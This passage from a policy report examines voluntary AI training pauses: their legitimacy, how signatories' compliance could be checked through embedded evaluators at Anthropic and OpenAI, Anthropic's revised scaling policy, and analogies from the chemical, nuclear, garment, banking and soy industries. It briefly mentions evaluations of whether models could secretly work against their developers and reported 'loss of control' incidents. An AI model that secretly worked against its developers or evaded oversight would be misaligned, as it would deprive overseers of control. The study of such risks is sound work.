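| Published reasons and dissents | People who suspect a hidden motive | Days | Companies choose what to reveal |
| Seats for outsiders | Smaller developers, users and foreign governments | Weeks to months | Companies can pick friendly outsiders or outvote them |
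| A citizens' panel | People who want the public involved | Three to six months | Companies can ignore its advice |
| Ratification by a legislature | People who deny companies the right to set limits | Months to years | The law covers one country |

Publishing the reasons for a decision is the easiest remedy, and it has some experimental support. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found that citizens responded better when politicians listened and explained themselves than when they just followed majority opinion. People who disliked the decision still found it hard to believe that politicians had listened. Publishing the dissents as well could help, because opponents would see that someone had made their argument before the companies signed. If a company's chief scientist thought a six-month pause was too short, the public would also benefit from knowing why.

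Seats for outsiders help only if they come with some power. In 1978 the US government enlarged the committee that advised the NIH on recombinant DNA and appointed more members from outside science. On a pause committee, a smaller developer might need the right to delay a new limit until an independent economist had studied its effect on competition. Outside groups could nominate the outside members so that the five companies don't choose their own critics.

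The Cambridge board's advice mattered because a city council with legal authority had asked for it. A panel appointed by companies would also need a way to influence decisions, so the companies could promise in advance to adopt each recommendation or publish a reason for rejecting it. Choosing members by lot would make it harder to fill the panel with allies, and paying members would let people with ordinary jobs take part.

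Approval by a legislature is the strongest answer to Karpf, because voters can remove legislators and a law can bind companies that never agreed. It doesn't guarantee a fair rule, since large developers can lobby legislators. American legislators also cannot consent for people in India or France, where the same models are used, so negotiators would need those governments' agreement for a global limit.

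The right remedy depends mainly on how long the pause will last. Companies responding to an immediate danger could stop training first and publish their reasons, dissents and an end date within days. If they wanted to extend the pause, they would have time before that date to give outsiders seats and hear from a panel. A cap with no end date would reshape the industry for years, and five companies should not be able to impose one without a law.

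## Checking that signatories do what they accepted

A developer that has stopped training will want to know whether its rivals have stopped too. If it can't find out, a rumour of cheating could end the pause as surely as real cheating. To keep its signatories, an agreement needs a duty precise enough to tell when someone has broken it, evidence that would show a breach, an examiner with access to that evidence, someone to hear disputes, and a consequence for breaches.

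### Two promises and how to check them

Suppose several developers promise not to begin a training run before 1 March. They also promise not to use any new model for capabilities research in its first 60 days. Their agreement could treat the promises like this:

| | No training run before 1 March | No capabilities research with a new model for 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Define a run by its total computing, and state whether more training of an old model counts | Define capabilities research, and list the safety work that may continue |
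| Evidence | Job records, saved copies of models, power use | Access permissions, logs of what staff and agents did with the model |
| Examiner | Someone who can see every large cluster | Someone who can read research logs and question researchers in private |
| Likely dispute | Is this a new run or the continuation of an old one? | Was this work for safety or for capabilities? |
| After a breach | Stop the run, delete its output and tell the other signatories | Restart the 60 days and keep the results out of the next model |

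The first promise is easier to check, because a frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks. The software that assigns jobs to machines records what each one is doing. Power use alone would not be enough to identify a run, since the same chips also draw power when they serve customers. A company could still split the run into several "experiments", each below the size limit, and combine the results later. The limit would cover such a run if it counted all the computing that goes into one model.

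Outsiders with good access can already find out when training runs finished. METR investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the months in which three unreleased models finished training, between July and October 2026. METR also used interviews and informal polls to learn how much Anthropic's staff relied on internal models in their work.

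The second promise is harder to check because it depends on purpose. A researcher who asks a new model to speed up some training code may be preparing a safety experiment, the next frontier model, or both. If the model suggests a better training method on day ten, the company can't forget it. A simpler rule would give only named safety staff access for the 60 days, so that use by anyone else would be a breach, whatever its purpose.

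An examiner would still have to check what those safety staff did. If a fraction *f* of all sessions with the model break the rule and the examiner reads *n* sessions at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When one session in 100 breaks the rule, reading 300 gives a 95 per cent chance. When one in 1,000 does, reading 300 gives only a 26 per cent chance, and the examiner would have to read about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. These figures hold only if the logs are complete and the examiner recognises any breach in the sessions read.

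The findings also have to arrive in time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July and appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later. A 60-day wait that began in mid-July would have ended more than seven weeks before the review appeared. A pact would need a confidential warning to the other signatories within days, followed by the public report. Disputes would have to be settled as quickly, so a small technical panel with a week to decide would suit a pause better than a court.

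### The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI appointed

The embedded evaluator is the closest thing AI developers have to such an examiner. In September, Amodei promised evaluators "employee-like access" so that they could verify that his company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Altman matched the promise for OpenAI. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence".

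Agreeing on terms was harder. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, cited two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking, on 5 October, strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its talks, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

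The first evaluator Anthropic appointed was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) stated that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that Anthropic would fund the work directly, although it thought pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Both ties give Accenture commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

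Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the next arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. It listed independence, including holding no shares in the company, among an evaluator's requirements. METR is more independent than Accenture. METR's money comes from individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

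Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may publicly dispute a removal without revealing the removed information.

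Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of access, where an evaluation needs it, to model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible. The details come from thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

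- Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. The two also intend a broader follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027.
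- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

### Whether the access matches the promise

thezvi's complaint about incomplete access is much better founded for OpenAI than for Anthropic:

| | Promised in September | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Like an employee's | Like a risk assessor's, with three exclusions | Chosen for each assessment; no access to Slack, the internal messaging system |
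| Staff | Direct contact | Staff may share as they would with a colleague | An approved list |
| Subject | Commitments, incidents, models and training | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed topics |
| Publication | No editorial control | No veto, but set categories of redaction | Redactions, with further limits on some findings |

None of the four assessments at OpenAI covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first job Amodei gave evaluators and the one most necessary for a pause. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, although Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

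Assessors must involve OpenAI's management before having a substantive conversation with anyone outside an approved list, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which relays reporting by NPR. An engineer who knew of a secret training run would be unlikely to mention it under those conditions. OpenAI responded that the industry had no established standards for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors. It calls the agreements a first phase, so later phases could still meet Altman's pledge.

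Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled that outside auditors bargained over small improvements in access, and that he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed him, so he may have a grievance, but the published terms support his complaint.

The case against Anthropic is weaker. Few employees anywhere can see everything, and access equal to a risk assessor's can fairly be called "employee-like". Excluding model architecture could still matter. An evaluator can check the date or size of a training run without knowing the model's design, but may need to know the design to judge whether a new kind of model would be harder to monitor. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers, and that the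 company generally tries to share such details when there is a strong reason. The promise that evaluators can publish without editorial control holds for METR but not yet for newer evaluators.

METR's November reports show that a company can hold back a lot even when the evaluator sees a great deal. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also said that this assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators. It therefore does not show how the new terms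 work.

Redactions had mattered less in March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR thought none of the five redactions kept the public from learning much more about the risk. The two reviews covered different subjects, so they don't establish that Anthropic has become more secretive. But readers have to take more of the November assessment on trust, though METR helped them by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

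An evaluator is also in a weak position if the company it is evaluating can end its access. Any company in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could have withdrawn partway through, for any reason. A pause agreement should count ending an evaluator's access as a breach, because otherwise a company could remove its evaluators just before it resumed training.

### How well companies kept the promises of 2023 and 2024

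In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on the first set of eight White House commitments, based on what the companies had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

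The rubric relies on what companies disclose about themselves, so a company that protected its weights with excellent security but published nothing about it would score zero here. A high score likewise doesn't prove that a company does what it says. The study is therefore good evidence about companies' openness but weaker evidence about their conduct.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because each company had to publish a safety framework. By early 2025, 20 companies had signed, and METR counted 12 published frameworks among them. Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues graded those 12 in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would have scored 52 per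 cent. Most companies had not specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, although the duty to stop was the strongest part of the Seoul text.

These scores measure the quality of companies' documents, not whether companies follow them. For a long time, there was little compliance or violation to observe. Most of the frameworks consist of what Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls if-then commitments. If a model gains a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place. A company cannot break such a commitment until the capability appears, and the company itself usually runs the tests for that capability.

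The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies on their policies, safety research and disclosures. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than today's. The grades reflect both whether companies kept their promises and what the experts think companies should do, and they predate Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to withdraw its promise to pause.

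### Breaking a promise and hiding the evidence

Keeping a promise is separate from disclosing enough for others to check it. The two are harder to separate in Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, was less sure and called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

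METR concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risks were low. So there was a gap in disclosure, and the public learned of it only because an outsider had read both versions. METR did not establish that the models had crossed the threshold, so it did not show that Anthropic had failed to comply.

An agreement can allow a few days to correct an incomplete report and reserve its heavier penalties for forbidden training. But if the penalty for hiding evidence is lighter than the penalty for the breach, a company that has cheated will hide the evidence. A company that keeps refusing to disclose evidence should therefore face the same penalty as it would for the suspected breach, once an independent panel has confirmed that the evidence matters and that the evaluator asked for it.

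A government can use a lawsuit to compel a company to hand over internal records, while an evaluator depends on the company's cooperation or on a law like the EU's. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations.

### Responsible Care, a programme without sanctions

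In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared for their reputation, and later that decade their trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members had to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and relations with neighbours. At first no outsider checked whether they did, and the association did not penalise those that fell behind.

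In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. They used federal records of toxic releases from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggested that, without penalties, companies could join for the reputation and keep operating as before.

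The companies estimated their own releases, and members differed from non-members in size and fame, which statistical adjustment may not have fully corrected for. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for these differences in a 2013 study with data up to 2001. They estimated that joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside it.

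In a companion study, the same two economists estimated that Responsible Care cut accidents by about 69 per cent. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion makes the news and costs the owner money, while a slow release mostly harms other people. A voluntary agreement might likewise reduce embarrassing escapes by AI agents without preventing quiet breaches of a training limit. The association later required outside certification, so these studies do not show how the programme works today.

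### Peer ratings and insurance at nuclear plants

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. All of them joined, because an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against the whole industry. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but the chief executives learn one another's at a private meeting. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

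The sociologist Joseph Rees described how this worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Peer pressure worked on the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania only after a regulator had shut the plant. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting enough change. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote the owner a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left.

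The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Nobody can say how much of that improvement INPO caused, because federal rules became stricter in the same years, operators gained experience, and there was no group of American plants outside INPO to compare against. Rees also relied heavily on interviews with people in the industry. The system has missed serious problems too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor.

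AI developers share nuclear operators' fear of being blamed for one another's accidents. They could copy the insurance link if an insurer agreed to charge more, or refuse cover, after a bad evaluation. The peer inspections would be harder to copy, because most nuclear operators in the 1980s were local monopolies that lost little by showing one another their methods, whereas an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see a direct rival's secrets.

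### Arbitration in Bangladesh and a rival without it

The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Clothing brands and two global union federations then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. More than 200 brands, most of them European, eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found. Brands had to help make repairs affordable and stop buying from factories that refused to make them.

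The Accord was a legally binding contract. A union that thought a brand had broken it could complain to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives. If that failed, the union could go to arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award. Unions brought two such cases in 2016. Both ended in settlements, and in January 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly to repair factories. The arbitrators kept both brands' names secret, so the cases did little damage to their reputations.

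Walmart, Gap and other North American brands formed a separate group, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which covered several hundred factories. It also inspected buildings, published results and cut off factories that did not cooperate. But the brands ran it, and no union could take them to arbitration.

The two groups reported similar results. By May 2018 the Accord's factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections. The Alliance reported 93 per cent when it closed that December. Each group measured its own progress, at different dates and in different sets of factories, so we cannot tell from these numbers which design worked better. They do suggest that arbitration was not essential for getting factories repaired. Both groups could take away a factory's customers, which was probably the stronger threat. The Accord's arbitration dealt with a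 different risk, that the brands would fail to do their part.

Laura Boudreau found more rigorous evidence for the Alliance's methods in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024). In an experiment with 84 factories, the Alliance enforced a legal requirement for worker-manager safety committees at some randomly chosen factories before the others. Those factories complied more with the law and scored slightly better on safety measures, with no sign of lower wages or employment. The experiment covered committees rather than building repairs, and did not test what makes a brand keep its promises.

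For AI developers, the closer parallel to the factories would be their suppliers of chips and cloud computing. But a pause binds the signatories themselves, so the Accord's route to arbitration is a more useful model than its inspections of suppliers. An AI agreement could give the other developers, or an outside body with no stake in the race, a similar right to bring complaints. It would also risk a rival like the Alliance, a second agreement that lets reluctant companies claim to take part on easier terms.

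### Early signs of failure

Evaluators' access often narrows in small steps. A company might move a project to a system the evaluators cannot open, or require a manager to attend interviews that used to be private. Evaluators could publish a short monthly list of what they asked for, what they received and how long it took. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise that its report on Anthropic will describe the limits of METR's access, but a monthly list would show a change sooner than an occasional report.

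Late reports are easier for outsiders to notice, provided there is a due date. The companies that promised the White House in 2023 to report on significant new models set no deadline. According to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the model's safety results, and OpenAI issued no such report for GPT-4.1. Some people argued that Google had broken no promise, because their commitment did not require the report to come out with the model. xAI did set a deadline when it published a draft safety policy in February 2025. It promised a revised version within three months but did not deliver it until August.

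Companies can also change what a promise means. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of superintelligence. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, left in May 2024 and claimed that the company had not kept this promise. Altman then reaffirmed the pledge, but The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* describes it as 20 per cent of computing resources for safety measures in general, a broader category that could include work the company would have done anyway. In a pause, evaluators would be more likely to catch a redefined term if each company had to classify every large training run before it started.

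## Renegotiating, leaving or ending the agreement

A developer that no longer wants to keep a promise may be able to get out of it without breaking it, by persuading the other signatories to change the terms, by giving notice and leaving, or by waiting for the agreement to expire. Drafters should settle the rules for all three before anyone signs, because once one company wants to get out, the others will judge any proposed exit rule by whether it helps that company.

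### Clauses that govern change

| Clause | Effect on signing | Effect on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| A review date, when the parties must meet and reconsider the terms | Easier, since doubters get a second hearing | Little change |
| Expiry unless the parties renew | Easier, since the commitment is short | Easier, since a party can leave by doing nothing |
| A rule for amendments | Easier for a company that expects to want changes, harder for one that fears losing a vote | Less need to leave |
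| A right to withdraw after notice | Easier | Easier than with no such right, but slow |
| A condition for lifting the pause | Easier, since each company can see what would end it | Easier once the condition is met, harder before then |

A right to leave can make parties more willing to sign, even if they never use it. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued that states accept more demanding obligations when they know they can leave. He counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals from more than 5,000 multilateral treaties since 1945. Many of those treaties required little, though, so the count is a poor guide to how often companies would leave an expensive pause.

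A notice period gives the other developers time to persuade the leaver to stay, and can remove the advantage of leaving first. If rivals need *r* days to restart training and the leaver must wait *n* days after giving notice, its head start is *r* − *n* days, or zero if *n* is larger. For example, if rivals need 20 days, a 30-day notice period eliminates the head start. This works only if the leaver remains bound by the agreement, and keeps its evaluators, until the notice period ends.

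The wording of the notice clause matters too. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, saying it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. An AI agreement should state that a company that suspends its notice must restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

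### Pauses with no condition for ending them

If a pause has no exit condition, nobody can show that it has lasted long enough or that someone is ending it too early. Such a pause tends to collapse when one party loses patience, if each party can restart the work alone. It tends to continue if restarting takes a joint decision, because nothing requires the parties to make that decision.

The first nuclear test moratorium collapsed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, but they never agreed on what would end the pause. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to announce any resumption first. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would, and carried out dozens of tests that autumn. The United States resumed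 within two weeks of the first Soviet test.

A pause can also last for years without anyone deciding that it should, as happened with American federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation. From 1975, federal rules required an ethics board to review each project before the government could fund it. The board's charter lapsed in 1980, and no administration appointed a new board. As a result, the government funded none of this research for 13 years, until Congress removed the requirement in 1993.

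### Anthropic's pause pledge and its replacement

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a developer changing its own promise to pause. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they required. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than it could put those safeguards in place. If a model came close to the next level, Anthropic would pause training until it had defined that level and could apply the safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

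In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its submission to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the pledge. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it "cannot commit" to following the second list alone. A duty to delay remains in two situations:

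- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

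A model counts as highly capable if it could achieve in one year what would take two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace of AI progress. Neither duty applies if several developers are close together and one of them is careless. A race is most dangerous in that situation, and Anthropic thinks stopping alone would do the least good there.

The company also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed one goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. The goal, which Anthropic set and assessed itself, was to find ways around its filters against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so.

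### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the new version. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, so reaching one did not persuade anybody else to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels, since the research organisation RAND had judged the strongest security standard "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*).

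The third reason is the strongest. If the safeguards were impossible, the old policy could have stopped Anthropic indefinitely while less careful companies continued. The first is weaker because Anthropic had handled unclear results by adding the safeguards anyway, and could have continued to. The second describes circumstances that can change, but Anthropic set no date for reconsidering the pledge if they did.

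Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's announcement explains the change at length but doesn't include the vote count or the Trust's advice.

### An amendment, a breach or a broken promise

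A breach is conduct that violates the version in force at the time, while an amendment changes that version by the stated procedure. Anthropic's version history (2026) records a small example of each from 2024. The policy required certain tests every three months, and the company finished one round three days late, which was a trivial breach. It then extended the interval to six months, which was an amendment.

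By this standard the change of February 2026 was an amendment. The company said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels, and there is no good evidence that its training at the time violated the old policy. But a company can follow its procedure and still go back on something people relied on. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that safety commitments from any developer are worthless.

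In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), speaking for himself, defended the change. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. His account fits the later versions, which made an exception for careless rivals, better than the first, which made one only for emergencies. A footnote in the first version also barred Anthropic from using the danger of other companies' language models to excuse the danger of its own.

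LessWrong readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued over a similar point. One thought it would be odd to read an unstated exception, "unless others are not also delaying", into a plain promise to delay.

The argument had started before 2026. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to define the tests for the fourth safety level before it trained any third-level model. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticized the company for dropping the detailed tests and questioned what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic could not change the policy "at any time", because it had a defined process for updates.

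That process protects outsiders less than it might seem to, because everyone who takes part is inside the company or belongs to a body the company created. In 2025 Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect, but version 3.0 also allows same-day publication. If a company can change a promise without anyone else's agreement, the promise is closer to a forecast of what its board will want. In a pact among developers, the other signatories would have to consent to a change.

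Some effects of the original policy outlived the pledge. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that safety frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, and Anthropic's board cannot amend those laws.

### How the later delay bears on the dispute

In April 2026, version 3.1 of the policy clarified that Anthropic was free to pause even when the policy did not require it. In November, the company used that freedom to delay its next large training run. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

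This supports Karnofsky, since the company evidently would still stop under a looser policy. It also weakens the argument for dropping the pledge. When Anthropic dropped it, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down alone, at least for six weeks.

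But the delay does not resolve the critics' main complaint, that nobody can hold the company to a pause. Anthropic chose when the delay started and can end it at any time. Amodei writes only that he hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time. The old policy might also have required more. The 2025 version required, at a minimum, protection against theft by governments for any model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. METR's reviews suggest that Anthropic's models are at least approaching that level of acceleration, and building such protection could take much longer than six weeks.

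Public pressure may have partly replaced the pledge as a constraint on Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally. If that criticism influenced the decision to delay the release, the reputation Anthropic built with its old promise still constrains it, though less predictably than a written obligation would.

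### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Forty-three banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 with United Nations backing. Members promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050, on a path consistent with 1.5°C of warming, and to set targets for 2030 within 18 months of joining. Membership eventually passed 140.

Republican officials objected to banks coordinating on climate policy. In October 2022 the attorneys general of 19 states demanded documents from the six largest American banks about their membership. Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, and all six banks left between 6 December 2024 and 7 January 2025. Several large Canadian and Japanese banks followed.

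In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the terms, aiming for well below 2°C while striving for 1.5°C. Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in ethical lending, left because it thought the new terms too weak. Larger banks kept leaving despite the looser terms. HSBC left in July, and Barclays and UBS followed in August. Barclays said that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's plans. The alliance suspended its activities later in August and closed on 3 October, but left its guidance online for banks to use.

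The banks' net-zero agreement may not have changed much while it lasted. In *Business as Usual* (2024), the economists Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found that banks with net-zero commitments had not cut lending to high-emission sectors more than other banks had. Members who saw little benefit had little reason to put up with the attacks. The sequence is therefore clearer evidence of how such an agreement collapses than of what was lost when this one ended.

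### The Amazon soy moratorium

In July 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign aimed at customers such as McDonald's, the traders that bought almost all the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon agreed not to buy any from newly cleared land for two years. They renewed the agreement repeatedly and made it indefinite in 2016.

Holly Gibbs and colleagues reported in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (2015) that nearly 30 per cent of new soy fields in the Amazon had replaced forest in the two years before the agreement. By 2014 the figure was about 1 per cent. The government was also enforcing its forest laws more strictly in those years, so the decline cannot all be attributed to the moratorium. In a 2020 study, Robert Heilmayr and colleagues tried to isolate its effect by comparing places and periods in which it did and did not apply. They estimated that it prevented about 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation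 in its first decade, plus or minus 9,000.

Brazilian law lets farmers clear part of their land, but the traders refused to buy soy even from legally cleared land. Farmers resented the agreement for this, and their allies attacked it in two ways.

The first was competition law. On 18 August 2025 investigators at Brazil's competition authority, CADE, opened a case against the traders and ordered them to suspend the moratorium within ten days. The investigators argued that competing companies were jointly setting their buying terms. A judge blocked the order a week later. CADE's tribunal restored the order in September but postponed its effect to 1 January 2026. In November a Supreme Court justice, Flávio Dino, halted the proceedings until his court had dealt with the underlying dispute.

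The second was tax. Mato Grosso, the largest soy-growing state, passed a law in October 2024 to withdraw tax benefits from companies in agreements that restricted farming more than the law did. Dino suspended it that December, but in April 2025 he allowed the main provision to take effect on 1 January 2026. A preliminary state audit estimated that the traders received about 4.7 billion reais in tax benefits between 2019 and 2024.

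Days after the tax provision took effect, Abiove, the trade association whose members include ADM, Bunge and Cargill, announced that it was leaving the soy moratorium, which ended it as an industry-wide agreement. Each trader can still refuse soy from cleared land under its own policy, but a farmer turned away by one company may now find another buyer. The traders left when staying became too expensive, before any court had made a final ruling in the competition case that could have made the agreement illegal.

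### The bird flu researchers

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Critics feared that the altered virus could escape or that terrorists could copy the method.

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in work that might make the virus more transmissible. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments and scientists discuss the risks. A World Health Organization meeting in February recommended a longer pause. The researchers continued the pause after the 60 days ended, without setting a new end date.

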